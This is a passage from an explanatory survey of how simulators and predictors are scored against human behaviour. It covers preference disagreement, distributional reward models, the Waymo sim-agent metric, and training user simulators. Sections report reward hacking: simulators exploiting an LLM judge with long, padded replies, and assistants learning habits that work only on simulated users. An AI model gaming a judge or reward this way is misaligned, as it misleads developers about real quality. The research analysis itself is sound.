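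Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which an R1 model and its ordinary counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, the R1 model focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model considered people's different backgrounds. A tendency to look for a single right answer would explain the difference, but 40 cases can't establish that the training caused it.

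The selection of items exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose only items on which at least a third of annotators were in the minority. On these items, a model that always answered 50% would never be off by more than 0.17, a smaller error than every average in the table. Scoring only disputed items rewards answers near 50%, much as scoring only extreme outcomes rewarded the extremist forecaster. On random samples of 1,000 items, the R1 models came closer to the actual split in 62% of comparisons, but they were no better at identifying which items would divide people.

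Small models trained on thousands of human labels beat the best language models on most of the datasets, so a developer who already has such labels should probably use them. The experiment used language models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated it with newer reasoning models. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the evidence on reasoning and disagreement as mixed.

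### What a single comparison leaves open

Chatbot developers collect a lot of data by asking people to choose the better of two responses. A *reward model* learns to predict these choices and gives each response a score, and the chatbot then learns to write responses that score highly. Many pairs get only one comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that even datasets with several annotators per item typically have only about three.

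By pooling similar pairs, a reward model may learn correctly that people choose response A half the time. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that this probability cannot reveal why. At least three populations would produce it:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | Chooses "no preference" if allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
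| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone's preference changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same person the same question twice separates stable tastes from indecision, as with the changeable and fixed populations described earlier. Distinguishing people who waver from people who have no preference requires a "no preference" option.

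If annotators disagree because their tastes differ, the chatbot could adapt to each user, whereas averaging their choices loses little if they merely waver. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data, with 512 single choices for each pair of responses and up to 64 repeats. Real datasets have far fewer of both for any one pair, so a developer would have to pool similar pairs here too.

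Some evidence suggests that much of the disagreement is stable. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disagreements in two preference datasets to recurring causes, including how long a response should be, how to format it, and whether the chatbot should have refused. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) finds that annotators' consistent habits account for much of the disagreement in the inference data used by LeWiDi, though only four people labeled those data.

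### Distributional preference learning

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the person's identity, the criterion they applied or a momentary lapse. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, an ordinary reward model ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average probability that people choose a response over the alternatives.

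Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant benefits users by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, but 80% of them choose the response without it, so the reward model scores that one higher. More comparisons would not help, because the choices don't show how much each user gains or loses.

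Distributional preference learning gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, response a has a normal distribution with mean μₐ and standard deviation σₐ, and the probability that someone prefers it to response b is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ brings the probability closer to 50% even when the other response is much better or much worse on average. The model can therefore learn σ from single comparisons, by pooling many pairs that involve similar responses. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores.

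The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people judged half of the response pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They didn't tell the model which criterion applied to which pair, but the method detected the conflict between the two. In the normal version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variance in scores when the model trained only on helpfulness judgments and 77% when it trained only on harmlessness judgments, but 53% when it trained on both.

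They also used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. In the version with fixed scores, ranking responses by the lowest 1% of their score distribution reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without this cautious ranking, that version preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, so learning a distribution was not enough to make it safer.

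A wide distribution doesn't show whether people's tastes differ or individuals waver, since both count as hidden context. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out another ambiguity in the normal version. Multiplying every μ and σ by ten leaves the predicted choices, the explained variance and the cautious ranking unchanged, so a standard deviation of 2 means nothing by itself. They fix the scale by recording whether each response exceeds two fixed quality thresholds. If 84% of judgments put a response above "acceptable" and 50% put it above "good", its mean is at the "good" threshold and its standard deviation is the distance between the two thresholds. In their experiments, these extra labels came from other reward models or language-model judges, so the scale depended on those models.

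Other successors are designed to represent distinct groups, which a single normal distribution cannot do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) learns a set of reward functions, each representing a coherent viewpoint. If 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, about 70% of the functions should score it higher. The method doesn't require data on which annotator made which choice. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) generates samples of a response's score and compares them with repeated human ratings of the same response. The samples can form several clusters, and did so more often for responses that divided people more strongly.

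Checking such models requires more labels per pair of responses than most preference datasets contain. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs. Even with 25 judgments, the observed share for a pair with a true 70/30 split has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so a tester should judge a reward model on all the pairs together rather than on its error for any one pair.

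## Predictors of how people and vehicles move

A traffic scene happens only once, whereas several annotators can label the same reply. A car approaching a junction could turn left or right, but the recording shows only the turn its driver took. *Sim Agents*, the rules page for a competition run by the self-driving car company Waymo, gives this as the reason for the competition's scoring method.

### The best of K paths

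Most predictors return K possible paths, and researchers usually measure how far these are from the recorded one. The *average displacement error* (ADE) of a path is its mean distance from the recorded path over all time steps. The *final displacement error* (FDE) is the distance at the last step. With K paths, the usual scores count only the closest:

minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖xₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yₜ‖

minFDE = minₖ ‖x_T⁽ᵏ⁾ − y_T‖

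Here yₜ is the recorded position at step t, xₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the position on the k-th predicted path, and T is the number of steps.

Counting only the closest path avoids penalizing a predictor for including a right turn when the driver happened to turn left. But it also means that the other paths can be as bad as they like. Suppose 90% of cars at a T-junction turn left and 10% turn right, ending up 20 meters apart. Each predictor below returns six paths. (The numbers are invented.)

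| Predictor | Mean final error of all six paths | minFDE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draws a left turn 90% of the time (correct) | 3.6 m | 1.1 m |
| Draws a left turn 50% of the time | 10.0 m | 0.3 m |
| Always left | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| One left, one right, four into a building | 16.7 m | 0 m |

The predictor that sends four cars into a building gets a perfect minFDE. The 50/50 predictor also beats the correct one, because its extra right turns lower the error when the car turns right and don't raise it when the car turns left. Averaging the error over all six paths doesn't solve the problem, because the predictor that always turns left then gets the best score.

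In a scene with several road users, it also matters whether the minimum error is taken for each road user or for the whole scene. Suppose car A goes first while car B waits, and a model predicts two futures, one in which both cars go and one in which both wait. If the cars are scored separately, each gets a perfect score, A from the first future and B from the second, although neither future is right. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the joint minimum, which scores all road users on the same predicted future, the one that is best overall.

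### How the Waymo challenge scores simulated traffic

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, scores probabilities instead of distances. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, call simulated road users realistic if they match the distribution of real driving. The score has five steps:

1. The simulator receives about one second of recorded movement, a map and the traffic signals. It produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds, updating every car, cyclist and pedestrian ten times a second.
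2. A program calculates features of each road user's behavior. The 2023 version had nine: speed, acceleration, turning rate, change in turning rate, distance to the nearest object, collisions, time to collision, distance to the road edge, and leaving the road. The 2025 version added running a red light.
3. For each road user and feature, the program makes a histogram of the values in the 32 futures, which serves as the simulator's predictive distribution. It adds 0.1 to the count in each bin so that no probability is zero.
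4. It looks up the probability of each recorded value and takes the geometric mean over the eight seconds.
5. It takes a weighted average over the features and then averages over the scenes. Higher is better.

Waymo's rules page describes a separate histogram for each moment, but the paper treats the moments as interchangeable. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* also describes putting all of a road user's simulated speeds into one histogram. Suppose a car's simulated speeds are slow 50% of the time, medium 30% and fast 20%, and the real car drove slowly for four seconds and then at medium speed for four. The simulation's score for speed is √(0.5 × 0.3), or 0.39. Even 32 exact copies of the recording would score only 0.5, because the recorded speeds are split evenly between two bins.

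The table shows some of the 2023 results. ADE averages over all 32 futures.

| Simulator | Score | ADE | minADE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random movement | 0.155 | 50.7 m | 50.7 m |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.287 | 7.9 m | 7.9 m |
| MTR+++ | 0.608 | 2.1 m | 1.7 m |
| MVTE (winner) | 0.645 | 3.9 m | 1.7 m |
| 32 copies of the recorded future | 0.722 | 0 m | 0 m |

MVTE's futures were on average almost twice as far from the recording as MTR+++'s, but they scored better. The score rewards variety. One of Waymo's own models scored 0.421 with 32 varied futures and 0.338 with 32 identical ones.

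Montali and colleagues treat 0.722 as a practical upper bound, but the copies were made from the recorded outcome they were scored against. A simulator with exactly the right probabilities would presumably score lower, though nobody knows by how much.

Recent simulators score just under 0.79 on the 2025 version. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865 for its own simulator and 0.7857 for the one in *RLFTSim* (2026), while *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists SMART-R1 at 0.7855. These scores cannot be compared with those from 2023 because the features and weights have changed. According to its *Challenges*, Waymo is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

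### What the Waymo score leaves unchecked

Pooling over time removes the order of events. In the example above, a simulated car that drove at medium speed first and slowly afterward would get the same 0.5 as an exact copy. Pooling can therefore hide whether a driver approaching a crosswalk braked in time.

Scoring the features separately can also miss errors in how they relate to each other. Suppose real drivers slow down near pedestrians, while simulated drivers slow down only when nobody is near. The simulated histograms of speed and of distance to the nearest object could still both match the real ones. The collision feature would catch some of these errors, but not the near misses.

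Collisions and leaving the road counted double in the score in 2023, and Cornelisse puts their current share at half, compared with 20% for all four motion features combined. The score records only whether each road user collides in a simulated future, not how often or how badly. Cornelisse tested this with 32 copies of collision-free recordings, which scored 0.82. Adding one collision to every copy lowered the score to 0.57, but adding a collision at every moment of a single copy barely changed it.

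The recordings contain errors. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road, and considers the collisions almost certainly labeling mistakes. A policy that copied the recordings but never collided or left the road would score 0.72, near the bottom of the leaderboard. That low score would be fair if the recorded collisions were real, because human drivers do crash, but if they are mistakes, simulators gain points by reproducing them.

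The final averaging has the opposite effect on real collisions because it uses probabilities instead of their logarithms, so it is not a proper score. Suppose 4% of cars collide in one kind of scene, and each scene has one scored car. Ignoring the smoothing, a simulator that never produces a collision averages 0.96 on this feature, while one that correctly produces collisions 4% of the time averages 0.96² + 0.04², or about 0.92. Several teams in 2023 filtered out futures with collisions, and Montali and colleagues warn that this removes rare behavior that real drivers show.

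Longer simulations, where vehicles enter and leave the scene, have a related problem. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) found that a likelihood score for the number of entering vehicles was highest for scenes that no vehicles entered, and replaced it with a comparison of whole distributions. The Waymo challenge avoids the problem by excluding everyone who appears after the simulation starts, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.

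Smoothing limits how well the score measures rare events. If none of the 32 futures contains a collision, the estimated probability is 0.1/32.2, or about 0.3%. A simulator that would produce a collision in 1 of 100 runs usually gets the same estimate as one that never could. The smoothing also treats neighboring bins separately, so a slightly different distance can have a much lower probability.

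The score covers only some road users, mainly those with long, complete recordings. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore also reports the rates of abnormal events among all moving road users.

A simulator can have a better Waymo score and still drive less safely. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the simulator with the highest score, 0.755, collided more and completed fewer tasks than policies that scored about 0.725 and had learned mostly by driving among copies of themselves. Developers who want realistic traffic may reasonably choose a different model from those who want a good driver.

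Perhaps most importantly, the score doesn't test how simulated drivers react to new driving software, which is what developers need them for. Entrants simulate both the self-driving car and the traffic around it, and the score compares both with what happened on the road. As with the customer simulators described earlier, a simulator can therefore predict responses to observed actions but be wrong about responses to assigned ones. Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries with driving software that the entrants don't control.

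### Feasible interactions and likely ones

Which of two cars goes first at a crossing matters a great deal, but predicting the wrong order may barely increase the distance error. Hugenholtz and colleagues test for this mistake directly. They treat the two orders as two *interaction modes* and distinguish them by whether the line between the cars rotates clockwise or counterclockwise.

The modes possible at a given moment are found by keeping both cars on their recorded paths and changing only their speeds. One car accelerates while the other brakes, within limits passengers would find comfortable, and then they swap roles. A mode is *feasible* if the cars don't collide. *Mode collapse* occurs when at least one feasible mode is missing from all K predicted futures.

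The researchers applied this to nuScenes, a collection of recorded street scenes. Only 351 of 16,756 vehicle pairs had paths that met within six seconds of each other, and 41 of those were in the test data. They compared AgentFormer, a learned predictor, with a constant-speed prediction and an "oracle" that received the vehicles' true paths but not their speeds. AgentFormer and the oracle each produced five possible futures.

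| Predictor | Actual mode included | Mode collapse | Joint minADE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentFormer | 89.3% | 69.8% | 2.86 m |
| Constant speed | 80.6% | 100% | 3.64 m |
| Oracle | 100% | 18.6% | 3.56 m |

The percentages are shares of the moments before the order became inevitable. AgentFormer had the best minADE but missed a feasible mode far more often than the oracle. Even the oracle missed some feasible modes, because five futures can't cover every combination when many cars interact.

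But a feasible mode can still be unlikely. A driver who could comfortably brake for another car might do so only one time in a hundred. If the less likely mode always had a probability of 7%, a perfect predictor that drew five independent futures would omit it 70% of the time (0.93⁵), which is about the same as AgentFormer's collapse rate. Hugenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores how likely or dangerous the missing mode is, and they consider most of the omissions harmless.

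The share of actual modes included is better evidence of a fault. If the two modes have probabilities r and 1 − r, five independent draws from the correct distribution miss the actual mode with probability r(1 − r)⁵ + (1 − r)r⁵. This probability is at most 6.7% for any r, but AgentFormer missed the actual mode 10.7% of the time. The difference could be due to chance, because the data include only 41 pairs of cars, with several moments from each. But this comparison needs only the recorded outcome, so a tester could repeat it on a larger dataset without deciding what is feasible.

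### Modes from clusters of recorded movement

Another way to decide which modes are possible is to borrow outcomes from similar cases. Tokoro, Taketsugu and Ukita (2025), in *MMCM*, do this for body movement, such as what a seated person will do in the next two seconds. Their score has four steps:

1. Compress a large collection of recorded movements and cluster them automatically. Each cluster is a mode, and the two collections they used gave 324 and 278 modes.
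2. For each test case, find recordings of people in a similar pose. The modes that contain their next movements are the valid ones.
3. Calculate coverage C, the share of valid modes that contain at least one prediction, and validity V, the share of predictions that fall in a valid mode.
4. Combine them as MMCM = 2CV/(C + V).

If a predictor reaches two of four valid modes and 40 of its 50 predictions are valid, C is 0.5, V is 0.8 and MMCM is 0.62.

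Tokoro and colleagues tested the score by using the borrowed futures as predictions and then degrading them. Removing the rare modes lowered MMCM much more sharply than it raised the usual best-match distance errors. Adding distorted movements also lowered MMCM but left the distance errors at their best possible values, because those errors count only the closest prediction. A common measure of diversity, the average distance between predictions, improved as the researchers added noise to the movements.

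Real predictors also make such mistakes. In one example, the model DLow stretched a person's arm from 0.55 to 0.94 meters. On one collection, DLow covered 57% of the modes, the most of the seven models, but only 54% of its predictions were valid. HumanMAC covered 47% of the modes, and 74% of its predictions were valid. The best overall score was only 0.52.

The list of valid modes is uncertain. The researchers matched people by a single frame, so someone sitting down and someone standing up might count as similar. A possible movement counts as invalid if it is absent from the collection.

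MMCM also ignores how common each mode is. Suppose 90% of people in some pose keep walking and 10% stop. A predictor that outputs one walking path and 49 stopping ones would still get a perfect score. Since the borrowed futures show roughly how often each mode occurs, a tester could also compare those frequencies with the predictor's.

### Calibration curves and ranks for movement

Ullah and Baca (2026) point out in *AeroCast* that researchers only indirectly check the probabilities of most predictors that produce several modes, using best-of-K errors or measures of diversity. Ullah and Baca score their own drone predictor directly, with CRPS, the logarithmic score and calibration error. Some researchers have also drawn calibration curves for predictions of how road users move.

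*Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) grouped predicted paths by their stated probability and counted how often the paths in each group were the closest prediction to the vehicle's actual path. These frequencies were close to the stated probabilities. This is a useful check on the probabilities, but the closest prediction may still be far from the actual path.

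Researchers can also measure the calibration of predicted regions, such as one that should contain a pedestrian's position two seconds from now with 80% probability. *Reliable Probabilistic Human Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Applications* (2024) plots how often people were inside such regions against the stated probability, and considers sharpness. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) adjusts intervals around a vehicle's predicted path to guarantee a chosen coverage rate. It notes that this guarantee alone doesn't show which parts of the path are reliable.

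A single calibration curve can hide differences between time horizons. In *Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories* (2021), an initial pedestrian model was better calibrated 2.5 seconds ahead than 0.4 seconds ahead. *Cyclist Intention Detection* (2021) draws separate curves for cyclists who are waiting, starting, stopping, turning or riding on. As with rank histograms, grouping by type of movement is a fair test only if the type is known when the prediction is made.

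The energy score, for which lower is better, would correct the ranking at the T-junction. The score for the final position, calculated from each predictor's full distribution, is 1.8 meters for the correct predictor, 2.0 for the one that always turns left, 5.0 for the 50/50 one and 11.7 for the one that drives into a building. The energy score would also work on whole paths or scenes, but it is not very sensitive to errors in how their parts relate to each other.

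Ranking chosen features would help with those links. Waymo already requires an ensemble of 32 simulated futures, so a tester could rank the recorded future among them on each feature. Ranking when a car first brakes would reveal timing errors that the Waymo score does not measure. Ranking a car's speed at its closest approach to a pedestrian would reveal simulated drivers who slow down in the wrong places. The 33 possible ranks can be divided evenly into a histogram with three or eleven bars.

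Waymo's validation set has about 43,700 scenes, which should be enough to draw separate charts for junctions, crosswalks and highways. But the scenes are nine-second windows cut from 20-second recordings, and some overlap. To judge how flat a chart should be, the tester would therefore need to resample whole recordings rather than scenes, as they would resample whole customers when one customer has several conversations.

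## Training simulators and training AI against them

Developers can also use the comparisons with human data described so far as training targets. They can adjust a simulator until it scores better against recorded behavior, then train an assistant by having it talk to the simulator. If the target favors the wrong distribution, the simulator will misrepresent people, and the assistant may learn habits that work only on simulated users.

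### Judge scores and the probability of real replies

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) tested how the choice of target affects a simulator. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to write the next reply in everyday conversations.

One target was a score from a judge, another copy of the same model. The judge compared the simulator's reply with the real one and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information. The other target was the log-probability the simulator assigned to the real reply. This is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so it is proper. The researchers tried each target with and without letting the model reason before replying.

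| Training target | Final judge score (maximum 2) | Mean log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge score | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge score, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Log-probability (supervised training) | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability, with reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

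The judge's scores rose throughout training, while the model assigned lower probability to real replies. If the log-probabilities are averages per token (a word or part of a word), which seems likely from their size, the typical probability of a token in a real reply fell from 2.8% to 1.2% without reasoning and to 0.004% with reasoning. Training on log-probability with reasoning raised it to 29%.

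For the last column, two annotators compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more appropriate reply or declared a tie. Neither judge-trained model won any comparisons. With only 200 judgments per model, each of the other percentages has a standard error of up to about 3.5 points, so the test can't distinguish between the two models trained on log-probability.

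The judge-trained models had learned to exploit the judge. They wrote very long replies, repeated details from the conversation, asked unnecessary questions, and sometimes put several alternative replies in parentheses. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was too expensive to use as the judge during training.

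A better judge would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a judge can't be fooled and gives one point whenever a simulated customer reacts to a refused refund the same way as the real one. If accepting the refusal is the most common reaction, a simulator that always accepts would score higher than one with the correct proportions, as it would on single-sample accuracy. A mixture of replies scores the average of their separate scores, so it can never beat the best-scoring reply. This is true of any reward that depends on one simulated reply at a time.

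*TRACER* (2026) describes a simulator that talks to an assistant until it converts, drops out or reaches a turn limit, and is then scored on how closely the conversation follows the recorded one. This trains the simulator on situations created by its own earlier replies, which next-message training does not. But by the same argument, a reward for resembling a single record could still favor the most typical conversation over a realistic mix.

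### Training the reasoning as well as the reply

Log-probability is harder to train on when the model reasons first, because many different thoughts could lead to the same reply and nobody can add up the probabilities over all of them. Gandhi and colleagues instead maximize

E[log p(y | x, z)],

where x is the conversation, y is the real reply, and z is a thought that the model generates from x. Each training step does two things. It raises the probability of the real reply after each sampled thought, and it favors thoughts after which the real reply was more probable than average. The average comes from 16 thoughts sampled for the same conversation.

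This quantity is never higher than the true log-probability. If two equally likely thoughts give the real reply probabilities of 40% and 10%, the average of the logarithms is −1.61. The overall probability is 25%, so the true log-probability is −1.39.

The target also discourages thoughts that commit to one outcome. The model writes each thought without knowing what the customer did, so a thought such as "this customer will leave" lowers the score when the customer accepts. The best-scoring simulator gives the correct range of replies after every thought.

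### Turing rewards

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train a simulator to write replies that a judge would mistake for a particular person's. The judge, a large language model, receives that person's earlier messages, the current conversation, and two replies in random order, one real and one simulated. It rates which reply is real on a scale from 1 (the real one) to 7 (the simulated one). If the rating is s, the simulator's reward is

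(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

A rating of 4 means the judge can't tell and earns 0.5, while ratings of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped the reward because simulators in early experiments had learned to write replies that the judge rated much more human than the real ones, a likely sign that they were exploiting the judge.

The cap reduces the incentive to always simulate the most typical reply but doesn't remove it. In the refund example, 60% of customers accept, 25% argue and 15% leave. Suppose the judge gives a 4 when the simulated and real customers react the same way, a 6 when the simulated reaction is the more common of the two, and a 2 when it is the less common. Without the cap, a simulator that matches the real proportions averages 0.50, and one whose customers always accept averages 0.63. With the cap, the averages are 0.45 and 0.57.

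Wang and colleagues asked 360 people to choose which of two replies a real user had written. In chats with AI assistants, people picked the Turing-trained simulator's reply 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a simulator trained on similarity to the real reply and 49% for one with only supervised training. In Reddit discussions, the rates were 50%, 52% and 41%, respectively.

If people couldn't tell simulated chat replies from real ones, they would pick the simulated reply as real 50% of the time. They picked it 57% of the time, with a margin of 5 points, which suggests that they notice a difference but misread it. Kang and colleagues raise this objection to reports of language models passing the Turing test. A judge who picks the machine as the human 70% of the time can tell the two apart quite well but mislabels them.

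The automatic tests of the Turing-trained simulator used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured how human each reply seemed, how similar it was to the real one, and how well it fitted the person and the conversation. These tests and the human test all score single replies, so a simulator could pass them while giving nearly the same reply every time in a given situation. A rank histogram of reply length would check the spread of the simulator's reply lengths.

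Another check compares the average log-probability a simulator assigns to its own replies with the average it assigns to people's replies. The two are equal for a correct simulator. Kang and colleagues found that the averages were close for models trained only to predict text, while models trained as assistants assigned much higher probabilities to their own replies than to people's. As a training target, they suggest a classifier that compares whole sets of real and simulated replies. The classifier would easily recognize a simulated set that lacked variety, provided the developer updates the classifier whenever the simulator changes.

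Wang and colleagues also tried training on log-probability with reasoning, which did worse than either judge-based reward. This does not necessarily contradict Gandhi and colleagues' results, because Wang and colleagues trained only the thoughts and left out the part of the method that directly raises the probability of the real reply. They also tested how convincing single replies were, which is what the Turing reward trains for.

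### How an assistant exploits missing behavior

A behavior missing from a simulator distorts test results, and if an assistant also learns from the simulator, training pushes it toward whatever the simulated users tolerate. For example, if they never become impatient, the assistant isn't penalized for asking another clarifying question, and if they are never confused, an explanation full of jargon works as well as a plain one. Kang and colleagues add that an assistant might learn to recognize simulated users and improve only with them.

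Suppose an assistant could learn either of two policies, with the success rates below. (The numbers are invented.)

| Policy | Patient users | Impatient users | Overall, if 10% are impatient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask many questions | 92% | 20% | 84.8% |
| Ask few questions | 88% | 70% | 86.2% |

If every simulated user is patient, training favors asking many questions. With real users, 10% of whom are impatient, asking few questions works better. Adding a few impatient users to the simulator might not be enough, because asking few questions works better there only when more than 7.4% of simulated users are impatient.

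Real users are difficult often enough for this to matter. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had a language model label about 239,000 user turns from real conversations with ChatGPT. The model labeled 14% of the turns as criticizing the assistant and 1% as praising it.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the user simulator. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user, and the other was the same model fine-tuned (trained further) on real users' messages. The researchers then tested each assistant with both simulators, and 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks.

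| Assistant's training | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with fine-tuned simulator | Win rate over untrained assistant, judged by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training against the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people showed no detectable preference for the resulting assistant. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator did well with both simulators and with people. Using a larger or newer model for the role-playing simulator did not significantly improve results, but the largest fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant than the smaller ones.

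The people in this study did only writing tasks, where the choice of simulator probably matters more than usual. In an automatic test on a wider range of tasks, the two trained assistants differed most on creative writing and showed no significant difference on math or coding.

The choice of simulator made less difference in an experiment by Naous and colleagues, who trained an even smaller assistant. On a set of tasks from real users, the assistant met 28.8% of the requirements before training, 39.8% after training with a role-playing simulator and a separate judge, and 41.4% after training with a simulator that had been trained to rate the assistant as well. Using the simulator's own ratings as the reward also cut computation by more than half. But these ratings correlated at only 0.38 with real users' ratings in another dataset, so the assistant may also pick up the simulator's mistakes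 about what people like.

Simulated annotators with too little variety can hide damage from training. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated people who choose between chatbot responses by combining several models and prompts and flipping 25% of the simulated choices at random. When a chatbot is trained on a reward model learned from human choices, its responses improve at first but can get worse with further training, even as the reward keeps rising. This is called *reward overoptimization*. The varied simulated annotators reproduced the decline, but a single GPT-4 prompt did not, so a developer who relied on that prompt would have seen no reason to stop training.

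### MIMESIS

*MIMESIS* trains a simulator on human data and then trains an agent against it. The simulator learned first from 21 million examples of human messages, then from 2,155 conversations in which users had explained their messages and reactions, and finally through reinforcement learning, partly on 13 difficult behaviors. The most common of these behaviors in the 2,155 conversations were judging an answer by a standard the user had not stated (285 cases), adding requirements late (94) and not fully answering clarifying questions (78).

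The training teaches a simulator how to be difficult, but does not try to make it reproduce these frequencies. In two-thirds of the practice conversations for this part, the simulator had to show an assigned behavior, and a judge scored whether it did so naturally and at a suitable point.

The simulator can also exaggerate a trait. In one τ-bench task, the customer is a private person, reluctant to share information. The real participant asked why the agent needed a name and ZIP code, then gave them. The larger simulator, with 9 billion parameters, kept refusing and asked for a transfer.

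The larger version matched the agent's success rates most closely. Its expected calibration error on τ-bench was 0.069, compared with 0.135 for Osim-8B (another trained simulator) and 0.188 for GPT-5.5. However, Osim-8B's communication style was more humanlike.

The comparison with people may also involve two different agents. *MIMESIS* reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users and with 82% to 84% of the users played by three leading models. But 63.6% is also the success rate in the human study of τ-bench described earlier, which used GPT-5.2 as the agent. If the human data came from that study, part of the gap could come from the newer agent being better. A simulator whose users were harder to serve than real people could then get a low error, because the better agent would make up for the harder users.

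The researchers next froze the simulator and trained an agent against it in five environments, such as travel planning and persuasion. They tested the agent in those five environments and three new ones, with nine simulated users not used in its training. The average score was 18.5 before training, 26.1 after training against GPT-5.5, and 29.5 after training against MIMESIS. The agent trained against MIMESIS did better with all nine users. Its average rose to 31.1 when another model used the simulator's private thoughts and next messages to coach the agent on its responses.

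Testing with unfamiliar simulators is more demanding than testing with the one used in training, but all nine simulated users were language models and may share the same omissions. The experiment by Suh and colleagues gives some reason to trust this kind of test, because the assistant that did best with unfamiliar simulators was also the one people preferred. Nobody has reported testing the agents trained against MIMESIS with people.

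### Using a verification score as a training target

If a developer trains a simulator to improve a score, or uses the score to choose among versions, the score on the same data will be too optimistic. In the earlier comparison of two simulators, the difference between their Brier scores had a standard deviation of 0.092 per case, or about 0.0065 for an average over 200 cases. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions on 200 cases, and their average scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.0065. The best-scoring version will look, on average, about 0.012 better than it is, which is more than the true difference of 0.01 between the two simulators compared earlier.

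The developer can avoid this bias by scoring the chosen version once on fresh human outcomes. These should come from people whose data was not used in training or selection, because a simulator may have learned the habits of individuals in its training data. If the developer then uses the results to change the simulator further, the next test needs another fresh set of outcomes.

Testing a simulator on new outcomes doesn't reveal errors that the score can't measure. For example, a simulator trained to flatten a rank histogram of message length could learn to draw every length from the baseline distribution. The histogram would then be flat for new customers too, although CRPS would reveal the error.

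A proper score is a safer training target, but it may still be insensitive to rare behaviors or to the links between parts of a conversation. The final evaluation should therefore include tests that the developer did not train on. Gandhi and colleagues detected the failure of their judge-trained simulators because they also measured log-probability and asked people.

Changing only the judge is a weaker precaution, since different language models may have the same preferences. One of the MIMESIS benchmarks used the same 23 tasks that the simulator had trained on, and GPT-5.5 served as a judge in both training and evaluation. The τ-bench results are more informative because they compare the simulator with people on tasks outside that set.

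A developer also needs new human data when the assistant changes, because its responses will differ and people may react to them in ways that earlier recordings don't contain. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and keeping them short, or repeatedly retraining the simulator. To check whether retraining is necessary, a developer can have a small group of people talk to the new assistant, then measure how well the simulator predicts their next messages. If its skill relative to the baseline has fallen, the developer should retrain the simulator before training the assistant further.
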